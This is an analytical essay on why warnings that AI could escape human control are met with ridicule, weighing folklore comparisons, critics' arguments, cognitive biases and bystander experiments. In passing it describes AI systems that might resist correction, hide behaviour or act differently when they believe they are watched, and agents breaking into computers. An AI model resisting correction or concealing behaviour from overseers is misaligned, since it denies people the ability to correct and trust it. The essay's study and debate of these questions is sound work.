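Wiener named his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, after the clay servant of Jewish legend, and proposed in its opening pages to re-examine the relations between science and religion. In October of that year, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as signs of a fear that had haunted people since "the mists of time". The age of the fear doesn't show whether people project the same nightmare onto every new invention or whether the old stories preserve a sensible lesson about making things one can't control.

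Elon Musk's October 2014 remark about "summoning the demon" belongs to the same tradition. He described the man in the stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon, and said it doesn't work out. The comparison makes fun of the man's confidence, but its serious point is that people who call up something powerful tend to overrate their control of it.

Musk's comparison of AI to a demon was a poor choice. A demon is wicked and has a will of its own, but Samuel denied that machines have a will, and careful versions of the warning don't require the machine to hate anyone. Musk gave a large audience the version that is easiest to refute, and gave critics a vocabulary they have used ever since.

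### Legend, religion and fairy tale

In a short 2015 essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the idea of AI overtaking its makers and ruling the world has "the earmarks of an urban legend", because it combines some scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. He compared it to the playground rumour that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same moment will die.

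Dennett was explaining why the idea spreads, and he may well have been right, since people do pass on stories that are thrilling and just about possible. But they would also pass on a true story with those qualities, so his explanation doesn't show whether this one is true. Dennett didn't claim that superintelligence was impossible in principle. His main complaint was that the alarm distracted people from a nearer danger, that they would hand control of civilisation to artificial agents that can't think. That is also a warning about automation, and it is fairly close to Wiener's.

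Maciej Cegłowski, the web developer who popularised "AI weenies", made the fullest comparison with religion in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). In it, a robot comedian improves itself over a weekend until its jokes kill everybody, a caricature that he said was meant to "vaccinate" his listeners. He also points out that the AI in these warnings resembles the genie of folklore, all-powerful and disastrously literal. Wiener had used the same comparison to make the danger easier to understand, whereas Cegłowski used it to make the danger sound like folklore. He granted, however, that the fault in these warnings lies in what people wrongly assume about minds, and not in the genie being stupid or malicious.

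Cegłowski argues against AI risk from both what he calls the inside view and the outside view, and he is unusually open about doing so. To explain the difference, he asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming. Someone taking the inside view examines the visitors' reasons, which may turn out to be very persuasive. Someone taking the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that this is a cult.

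His inside arguments are real rebuttals. He argued that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control over others, since even Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. Complex minds probably have complex motives, so a paperclip maximizer might spend its days writing poems about paperclips. A brain has no separate part for neurosurgery that its owner could operate on repeatedly to become the world's greatest neurosurgeon, and an AI system may be just as interconnected. In practice, he said, AI had improved because developers trained fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data, so a machine could improve itself only by retraining on more data.

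Later events have weakened that last argument the most. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, remarked in an interview on how little programming he had done himself while building advanced models, because other AI systems did so much of it. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, a sceptical column, includes the remark. Progress through machines that help to build their successors is slower than it would be with a program that rewrites itself over a weekend, and Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, told the columnist that he expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve. Another of Cegłowski's arguments could always be used to support the warnings as well. He said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so nobody is going to design a superintelligence whose values stay safe through thousands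 of revisions. Many of the people he was mocking would agree, and are worried for that reason.

The comparison with religion belongs to the outside view. Cegłowski observes that the imagined AI has the attributes of God, that believers feel they must act at once and need money, and that the creed promises immortality in four different ways. This may be true of some people in Silicon Valley, and it gives a reason to suspect that they believe for comfort and not on evidence. But immortality comforts people who hope for superintelligence, and is hardly a reason to expect that it will kill everyone. Someone can also think that a very capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous while rejecting nanotechnology, uploaded minds and the other ideas that Cegłowski says anyone persuaded of AI risk has to accept.

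People who warn about AI also use the religious comparison against each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to avoid "doomerism", by which he partly means thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He complains that some people called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Amodei's essay at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says the term "quasi-religious" is an attempt to lower the status of anyone much more worried than Amodei. Since Amodei himself thinks the danger is serious, he can't mean that the belief is religious merely because it concerns a catastrophe. His complaint about evidence is more useful, because the people he criticizes can answer it by producing some.

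Machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng timed his letters about AI warnings for Halloween. One of them, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, appeared in an issue of The Batch with a cartoon of a man pulling a lever to bring a robot maid to life, as in a Frankenstein film. Ng writes that scenarios in which AI decides to "take over" owe more to science fiction than to science. He spends most of the letter on why well-informed people might exaggerate, and doesn't say which step of the warning fails. To his credit, he ends by admitting that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight.

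The comparison to a fairy tale appeared in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, responded with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026). He was appalled that they could say such things about their own product and keep building it. A day later he published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which uses the phrase only in its title. He makes a technical claim there, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, it lies "many, many key technical innovations away". In his view, enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, and the hope that the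 models will work out the rest for themselves is an old trope from the 1960s.

One reader objected in a comment that early in 2026 the best models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had solved it completely. If that is even roughly right, people should be cautious about predicting how long the missing innovations will take, though it doesn't prove that language models can become superintelligent.

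Two other readers commented on Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. One wrote that if language models can't lead to superintelligence, researchers will look for another method. The other, a self-described safety researcher who is sceptical of language models, wrote that if Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible in the way time travel is, he should say so loudly. That is a fair request, because saying that nobody knows how to build something yet, which was true of the aeroplane in 1890, is a much weaker claim than calling it a fairy tale.

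Newport still thinks that chasing superintelligence made OpenAI reckless. He compares the experiments behind the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". On this view, people who believe in an imaginary monster can do real damage, as happened in one well-documented historical case.

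### What happened when officials looked for vampires

The comparison of AI warnings to belief in vampires has no well-known author or standard text, unlike the comparisons to demons and fairy tales. People who make it usually mean that the warning is an old horror story retold in modern terms.

People who worry about AI can also use the vampire comparison. In Bram Stoker's *Dracula* (1897), Professor Van Helsing says of the vampire that in an enlightened age "the doubting of wise men would be his greatest strength". Applied to AI, this suggests that people who laugh at the danger are helping it along. That is true if the danger is real, and it's a good reason to investigate. But the doubt isn't evidence of danger. Wise men would doubt just as much if there were no vampire, so their doubt shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is one.

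Officials did investigate reports of vampires in the eighteenth century. In 1725 the people of Kisilova, in a part of Serbia that Austria had recently taken from the Ottomans, said that a dead peasant named Peter Plogojowitz was killing them. Nine villagers had died within eight days, and on their deathbeds they said that he had come to them in their sleep and throttled them. The local imperial official, Frombald, wanted to ask the authorities in Belgrade before anyone opened the grave, but the villagers threatened to abandon the village, so he went with them. He reported a corpse with hardly any smell, fresh skin under a peeling outer layer, what looked like new nails, and blood at the mouth. The villagers staked it and burned it. Frombald told his superiors that if this was a mistake, they should blame the terrified crowd and not him.

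A few years later, 17 people died within three months in another Serbian village, Medvegia, and the survivors blamed Arnold Paole, a militiaman who had died about five years before. This time the army sent surgeons. In January 1732 Johann Flückinger and his colleagues opened the graves, dissected the bodies and signed a report, witnessed by two officers, that listed which corpses had decayed and which were in a "vampire" condition. The second group included a woman of about 60 whose neighbours had known her as thin all her life and were amazed that she had grown plump in the grave.

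The army surgeons described what they saw fairly accurately. They knew a great deal about wounds, but they seldom saw bodies that had been buried for weeks. Gas from decay bloats a body, so a thin woman may look fat, and it pushes dark fluid up to the mouth. The outer skin comes away and exposes a fresher-looking layer, and the nails drop off and leave beds that look like new nails. Paul Barber's *Vampires, Burial, and Death* (1988) explains the old reports this way.

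The matter officially ended in 1755, after a case outside Serbia. At Hermersdorf, on the border of Moravia and Silesia, people had dug up and burned the body of Rosina Polakin. Empress Maria Theresa sent two medical men to investigate, and her physician, Gerard van Swieten, reviewed the evidence. He attributed well-preserved corpses to ordinary causes such as cold and a lack of air in the coffin, and the rest to fear and ignorance. The empress then forbade villagers and clergy to deal with such corpses on their own authority.

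This history gives sceptics about AI a good deal of support. The witnesses were sincere, some had professional training, and they signed their names to what they had seen, but there were no vampires. So Hubinger's sincerity doesn't settle much, and neither does the fact that senior staff worry more than junior staff. People who know how to train a language model may be no better at predicting a superintelligence than the surgeons were at interpreting what they found in a grave. Everyone in Medvegia also knew the vampire story before the digging began, and they used it to interpret a plump corpse.

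People who worry about AI can also draw a lesson from the vampire story. Van Swieten discredited the vampires by offering an explanation for what people had actually seen, which someone who simply laughed could not have given the villagers. The 17 deaths were real, and an infectious disease seems the most likely cause, though nobody has established which one. A visitor who scoffed at the vampire and went home would have been right that it didn't exist, but would have left the villagers with whatever was killing them.

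### Testing the comparison as an argument

All these comparisons share a structure, which their authors rarely write out:

1. The warning about AI is the same kind of story as those about vampires, demons or genies.
2. Stories of that kind are false.
3. So the warning about AI is false.

The argument depends on what "the same kind" means. If it means a shared plot, the first premise is true: someone makes or summons a powerful helper, gives it careless instructions and loses control. But then the second premise fails, because real events sometimes follow that plot. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were ruining the sugar crop. The toads did little about the beetles, bred in huge numbers and poisoned the native animals that ate them, and nobody has been able to get rid of them.

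A good plot can distort people's judgement about what deserves attention. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that superintelligent machines are possible and ask how much people should worry about them. They call superintelligence a "charismatic" threat, drawing on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma. If they are right, superintelligence may get more than its share of attention compared with duller threats, even if the danger is real. Why such stories grip people, and why they so easily become comic, is a question for psychologists.

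"The same kind" could instead mean a story with no mechanism behind it. The vampire story is weakest here, because nobody could explain how a corpse left a closed grave and returned without disturbing the earth. The warning about AI does have a proposed mechanism, in which people specify goals badly and the system is capable enough to resist correction. Engineers have seen badly specified goals many times, as with the boat in the lagoon. The rest is conjecture, and *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) blames the field's habit of bold prediction partly on its fuzzy core assumptions. The strongest critics on this point don't rely on comparisons to folklore. For example, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that a rogue system would run into many physical limits and that researchers would have several natural checkpoints at which to intervene.

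A doomsday story can have a credible mechanism and still be false. Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They knew of a reaction that might do it, in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski notes that they could trust this result because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence, so nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, and the reassuring answer is as uncertain as the frightening one.

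The critics have a stronger case when they say the warnings can't be checked. Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which relies on a comparison with evolution, is "more of an extended metaphor than an argument" and gives them no theory that data could falsify. Vampire folklore can't be falsified either, because villagers who open a grave and find a decayed corpse conclude that they have the wrong grave, while those who find an intact one conclude that they have found their vampire. Someone who treats an AI system's bad behaviour as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, makes the warning uncheckable in the same way.

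The warning doesn't have to take that form. A system might hide something, and researchers can test for this, for instance by comparing how a model behaves when it appears to believe it is being watched and when it appears to believe it isn't. These tests cover only existing systems. Nobody can yet examine a superintelligence, which limits the evidence for claims that people will control it as much as for claims that they won't. People on both sides can still state beforehand which results would change their minds. Frombald hadn't decided what an ordinary ten-week-old corpse should look like before he inspected the grave in Kisilova, so he couldn't tell that the body was ordinary.

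## Why can the idea seem absurd before the argument is heard?

Many people react to the warning about AI before they hear the argument for it. According to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, most people first respond with a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief, and fear often comes only after they have thought about it for a long time. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of more powerful AI, has seen many of these reactions but gives no figures for them.

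PauseAI explains the disbelief mainly by listing biases, or systematic errors in how people think. These biases may explain why someone dismissed a warning for a bad reason, but they explain it equally well whether the warning was true or false. Most of the evidence for them concerns fires, diseases and political forecasts, and has to be extrapolated to AI.

### Judging a claim by how it sounds

The absurdity heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging a claim false because it sounds unlike anything one has known, without examining the reasons for it. Most people know machines as things that need charging and sometimes jam, so the claim that a machine could take control of the world sounds false to them at once.

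Dismissing claims that sound absurd usually works. People lose nothing by deleting an email from a prince who offers to share his fortune. Nielsen, who takes the danger of AI seriously, agrees that ignoring wild-sounding scenarios is usually a good idea. But he also mentions the French aristocrats of the 1780s, who were confident of their position and could not imagine that a republic would guillotine the King a few years later.

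Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on when the shortcut fails. Good evidence should outweigh a first impression. Someone used to seeing things fall may find it absurd that anything should rise, but a person who can calculate the lift on a helium balloon should trust the calculation. The shortcut also fails when everyday life changes a great deal over the period in question, which Yudkowsky thinks usually happens within fifty years. He doesn't conclude that anything can happen. Much of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, but as far as he knows, none of it violated the conservation of energy.

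His example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest. In 1913 prosecutors accused him of fraud for selling shares by making "absurd and deliberately misleading" claims that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic by radio. Engineers sent a voice across the Atlantic in 1915. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted some of his associates.

Yudkowsky goes further and says that crying "Absurd!" has predicted the future so badly that people would have done better to say "I don't know". That is hard to check, because the absurd-sounding claims that people remember are mostly the ones that came true. Whether he is right depends on what share of all absurd-sounding claims come true. Under one standard scoring rule, a forecaster gets a penalty of ln(1/p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, someone who says "I don't know" gives each answer 50% and gets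 a penalty of 0.69. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1% chance gets a penalty of only 0.01 when the claim is false, but 4.6 when it is true. The dismissive forecaster does worse overall only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. For someone who gives each claim one chance in a million, the threshold is about 5%. To find the real percentage, one would need a full list of the claims that sounded absurd in, say, 1900, including the forgotten ones.

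Alexander doubts that anyone can avoid the shortcut of dismissing ideas because they sound absurd. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper the length of Ireland, then wondered whether he was dismissing it merely because it sounded silly. He decided that a careful calculation would have the same weakness. If he showed that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he checked that, he would be assuming that they have no secret construction technology, and at some point he would have to stop checking and call something absurd.

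Alexander thinks people may stop at calling an idea silly if their readers already agree that it is, but not if they claim to be settling a real dispute. When he was young, a friend recommended a book that used scientific-looking studies to prove extrasensory perception. He looked for rebuttals but found only people laughing at the idea, so he learned nothing about the studies. He also suggests asking why a claim has come up at all. Neom deserves some thought because a government says it will build it, so anyone who calls it absurd has to explain why the government would waste the money. Alexander's explanation is a megalomaniac king whom people are afraid to contradict. By the same rule, anyone who finds the AI warnings absurd has to explain why prominent AI researchers give them. Alexander admits that this means guessing at motives, which he hates doing.

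Yudkowsky drew on history, and Alexander made a general argument about reasoning. Neither measured how people respond to warnings about AI, so the absurdity heuristic is a plausible description of that response, but not a research finding.

### Nothing like it in memory

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic and have good experimental evidence for it. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues had students read about an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B. Some read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Students asked to imagine having the disease with the easily imagined symptoms thought themselves more likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. Those asked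 to imagine having it with the hard-to-imagine ones thought themselves less likely to catch it.

The second result matters more here, because it suggests that trying and failing to picture a danger can make it seem less likely. Few people can picture losing control to a superintelligence in any detail, and there is no news footage to help them. In the experiment, though, students guessed how likely they were to catch an invented disease, and such guesses may have little in common with a considered opinion about AI.

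Human extinction also differs from other dangers because nobody can ever remember an example of it. As PauseAI points out, people will not see it until it is too late. Anyone looking back over history will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small, so the lack of a past extinction is weak evidence of safety. The lack of a smaller disaster is better evidence, because there would have been survivors to remember it.

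Normalcy bias is the tendency to underestimate a possible disaster and expect life to go on as usual. PauseAI says that about 80% of people show signs of this bias during disasters. The group also repeats a report that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers, and that around 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. These figures are second-hand, and bias isn't the only possible explanation for the delay. In the South Tower, which the second plane hit, an announcement had told people that their building was safe, so some of those who delayed were following instructions.

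Those people also had smoke, noise or an alarm to respond to, whereas someone who hears about superintelligence has only an argument. PauseAI's other example is closer to the AI case. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that its seals might fail, and his managers did not act on the warning. The danger was technical and invisible, and 24 earlier flights had come back safely. But people remember Boisjoly because he was right. Engineers who warn of failures that never happen don't become famous, so his case can't show how often managers are wrong to overrule a worried engineer.

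Another reason for disbelief is that the idea is horrible. Nielsen thinks that people naturally don't want to believe in large-scale death or think about it, which is close to what Turing called "Heads in the Sand". Researchers who build AI have a more personal reason. Yoshua Bengio, who changed his mind about the danger in 2023, said in an interview quoted by PauseAI that pride makes it hard for researchers to admit that decades of their own work might endanger humanity. His account is honest and believable, but he is explaining an opinion he has given up, and researchers who still hold it would probably give reasons for it rather than cite pride.

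### What the films do

People who hear that AI might escape human control often think of *The Terminator*, in which a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and later sends a robot assassin back in time. The association could make the warning seem absurd, because the film is fiction, but it could also make people more afraid. In a passage quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all if science fiction hadn't shown them killer robots first.

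The political scientist Charli Carpenter complained in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely look for it in observational data. She and Kevin Young then ran a survey experiment about weapons that could select and attack targets without a human decision, publishing it in 2018 and summarising it for Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public.

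Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

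The name used for the weapons made no difference, and across the whole sample neither did answering the film questions first. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the keenest fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the name didn't affect support for a ban either, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots themselves are scary.

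The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so they could tell that thinking about films had little effect on most people. Because they had no control over who watches science fiction, it is unclear whether fans oppose the weapons because of the films or because people who enjoy such films are warier of these machines to begin with. Fans who answered the film questions first reacted more strongly, which is better evidence that the films matter, but these fans were a small part of the sample.

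The experiment is good evidence that a frightening name or a reminder of Hollywood isn't enough to scare the public. It is much weaker evidence about ridicule, because Young and Carpenter asked whether people opposed a kind of weapon, not whether AI might escape human control or whether that idea sounded silly. The films may still make the warning easier to laugh at.

People who explain AI risk to the public disagree about whether to mention *The Terminator*. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, Matthew Yglesias calls Skynet "a decent introduction to the AI risk problem", though he sets the androids aside. PauseAI objects that films teach people to expect a happy ending, where the machine makes a foolish mistake and the hero outsmarts it. If so, a film might persuade someone both that the danger is possible and that people would win.

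### When the story is too good

A vivid story can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates.

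Those estimates can't both be right. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, and every future that includes both the invasion and the breakdown in relations also includes the breakdown. The invasion made the story easier to believe because it gave a reason for the breakdown, but it also made the story less likely because it was one more thing that had to happen.

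Readers can picture an AI takeover more easily if the writer names the company, the month and the laboratory that makes the virus, but each detail lowers the chance that things will happen in exactly that way. Readers who remember this can still use the story as an illustration of one route among many. Nielsen complains that some writing about the danger confuses "narratively plausible fiction with fact". Detailed stories about a future in which AI cures every disease and nothing goes wrong invite the same mistake.

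Fiction can also change attitudes that have little to do with probability. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although many had assumed they would. The research wasn't about AI, and it measured what people thought was justified, not what they expected to happen.

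When people warn about AI in general terms, listeners may find the danger too hard to imagine and dismiss it. A gripping story can make the danger easier to imagine, but listeners may then believe it more than the evidence warrants.

### From monster to clown

None of this explains why people should laugh at the idea, since they could find it unlikely without finding it funny. The philosopher Noël Carroll proposed an explanation in 1999, when he asked how the same monster can be terrifying in one film and comic in another. His theory has three steps:

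1. Some things break the categories that people use to sort the world. A zombie, for example, is both alive and dead.
2. When such a thing also threatens people, they find it horrifying.
3. When the threat goes away, only the muddle of categories is left, and people find that funny.

Carroll was writing about film monsters, and his theory is an interpretation, not the result of an experiment on audiences. Trifunović, Mandić and Baković (2026) apply it to AI in *From Apocalyptic Threat to Object of Mockery*. They argue that an intelligent machine breaks a basic category because it combines a lifeless object with something like a living mind. If people also believe that it might seize control, it meets both of Carroll's conditions for horror. They add that people who warn about AI may be influenced by the same effect, so the theory can be used against people who believe the warnings as well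 as those who mock them.

To see how the horror turns into comedy, the researchers collected jokes about AI's blunders from social media and from lists of the funniest failures, which they found by searching for phrases such as "AI fails". The lists had more than a hundred examples, but many were repeats and about fifty were original. The researchers read these beside articles about apocalyptic risk. In one example, ChatGPT mistook a picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek for the *Mona Lisa*. In another, Google's chatbot recommended adding petrol to spaghetti sauce to make it spicier. When a Serbian user asked about the breed of "the dog Enapio" in a well-known song, ChatGPT replied that Enapio was a mongrel. The song has no dog, and the user had made up the name by moving the spaces in the Serbian for "and then got drunk".

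In Carroll's terms, a machine that makes such mistakes is still a strange mix of object and mind, but it no longer seems dangerous. Trifunović and colleagues also draw on two older theories of humor. According to one, people laugh at a clash of ideas, here between the enormous powers companies advertise and a picture of a six-fingered hand. According to the other, people laugh because they feel superior, which fits the user who tricked the chatbot about the dog.

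The researchers mainly claim that mockery expresses more realistic risks than fear does. They point to stories that are funny until one thinks about the consequences. In 2023 a lawyer cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2025 two American newspapers printed a summer reading list that included books nobody had written. A chatbot meant to help New York businesses told owners they could serve food that rodents had nibbled. The researchers think such stories spread quickly because they are funny, and that people learn from them to be careful with everyday tools. They also think people who laugh can easily become afraid again once they notice how much they rely on a machine that makes these mistakes.

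That is a reasonable case for the usefulness of jokes about chatbots, but the researchers interpreted texts and did not measure anyone's reaction. They can't tell whether people who laughed at the spaghetti recipe became more careful or merely felt cleverer than the machine. Part of the contrast also came from their method, because they searched for jokes about mistakes AI had already made and for articles about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The jokes were bound to look more realistic. A collection of jokes about robot uprisings might have led to a different conclusion. A risk can also be more realistic than another without being more serious, just as a sprained ankle is a more realistic worry for a climber than a fatal fall.

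If Carroll is right, people who laugh at AI have already decided that it is harmless, so their laughter can't be evidence that it is. The theory also predicts that a blundering chatbot will seem less funny to people who have just read about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. Researchers could test this prediction.

### Why informed people still disagree

First impressions can't fully explain why the warnings seem implausible, because people who have thought about AI for years still disagree. In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for where these people's arguments diverge. They studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, from its first episode in April 2018 to March 2026.

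They used AI models to break each guest's remarks into a conclusion and the premises behind it. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and value judgements. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different speaker, and found that 82% of the pairs were contradictory. They then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all their other differences.

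The table compares each type's share of these root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the arguments. If people disagreed equally about everything they mentioned, the two columns would match.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Good and bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

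The two sides disagree mostly about how things work and what will happen, and less about present facts or values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will counter bad ones, whereas Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

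These arguments depend heavily on unstated assumptions. Across all the topics in the study, speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, and the models had to infer them. This fits Alexander's point that every argument rests on something that seems too obvious to defend. When one person assumes that engineers can always correct a machine and another assumes that they can't, each may find the other's conclusion absurd without knowing why. Koçak and colleagues also found that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47, and suggest that the pessimists may have felt they had more to explain.

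The study is limited because one host chose the guests, and people don't always give their real reasons in an interview. The researchers also relied on AI models to find the premises, although two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. The main result agrees with an earlier project in which experts from both sides argued with each other for months. They hardly changed their minds, but they also disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts.

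Nielsen compares the dispute about superintelligence to the early one about global warming. At the start of the twentieth century, the leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether human emissions could warm the climate, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the argument about superintelligence still relies on simple models, and that people differ in how much they trust them.

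Some experts may also be rejecting a warning they don't know well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the worry that a machine might resist correction. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

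The survey can't show whether learning the arguments leads people to accept them, because Field measured familiarity and concern at the same time. Concern may come first, since someone who is already worried has more reason to read about the subject, while someone who finds it silly will soon stop reading. Astrologers, for example, know far more about astrology than astronomers do and believe in it far more, because people who think it is nonsense rarely study it. A third factor could also produce both familiarity and concern. A researcher whose friends work on AI safety will pick up the vocabulary and may pick up the worry too, whatever the quality of the arguments. To separate these explanations, researchers could teach the arguments and the best objections to a random half of a group of unconcerned experts, then see whether that half became more worried than the rest.

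## How does fear of being laughed at keep people silent?

Experts answer a survey like Field's with no colleague listening, but in a meeting they might say something different, or nothing. Suppose ten engineers are having lunch, and four of them privately worry that AI might escape human control. Each of the four sees the other nine eating calmly and takes this as a sign that there is probably nothing to worry about. Then somebody jokes about Skynet. Anyone who raises the subject now risks being laughed at, so nobody does. Each of the four concludes that the other nine find the idea silly, and a new colleague at the table concludes that all ten do.

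Fear of being laughed at can keep people silent and lead to what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. This can happen without anyone lying or hearing an argument. Each step in this explanation is plausible, but the best-known evidence for it comes from research on other subjects.

### Smoke in the waiting room

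In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the experimenters let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room, according to a textbook from the New Mexico college CNM. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three, and others sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

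| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 38% (three groups out of eight) |
| One student and two calm actors | 10% (one student out of ten) |

Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If each student in a group of three had independently had the same chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only 38% of groups, so the students were evidently affecting each other. The sample was small, but the gap is very large.

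The students may have stayed put because they took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Each one tried to look composed while checking how the others were reacting, so everyone saw composed faces. Afterwards, students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

They may also have left the problem to somebody else. Macmillan's psychology textbook describes another experiment, in which people overheard a stranger apparently having a seizure. Everyone who thought they were the only listener went to help, 85% of them within a minute. Among people who thought four others were listening, only 31% tried to help before the seizure ended. They couldn't see the other listeners, so they couldn't have been reassured by how calm the others looked. A researcher who says nothing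 about AI risk may likewise be quite worried but assume that someone better qualified is dealing with it.

### The alarm as permission

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) prefers a third explanation, embarrassment. He argues that the students in groups were reluctant to look foolish, not to waste effort. Most students who were alone did get up, after all, and that took just as much effort.

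He then asks what a fire alarm is for. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he says he can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of one. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that "it's socially okay to react to the fire", so nobody loses face by walking out.

Yudkowsky expected no signal that would make it respectable to worry about AGI. Even the people building a technology can think it is decades away when it is nearly finished. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two flew in 1903. So anyone who waits for such a signal may wait too long. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted his conclusion: "You can either act despite that,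 or not act."

The experiment doesn't support embarrassment as the explanation as strongly as he suggests. A student who decided the smoke was harmless because two other people seemed to think so would have stayed seated without feeling embarrassed. The students who blamed the air conditioning may have been making excuses, or they may have believed what they said. Latané and Darley's three conditions can't separate these explanations, because both predict fewer reports when other people are present.

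His conclusion also depends on there being evidence of danger. If no alarm will ever sound for AGI, the lack of one is no reason to relax or to worry. Someone who expects an alien invasion could say just as truthfully that no alarm will sound for it.

### From six minutes to twenty years

Latané and Darley's smoke experiment can show that people rely on each other's calm, but not that the calm people are usually wrong. There was no fire in the building, so the two actors were right to ignore the smoke, and the few students who reported it were raising a false alarm, though a sensible one.

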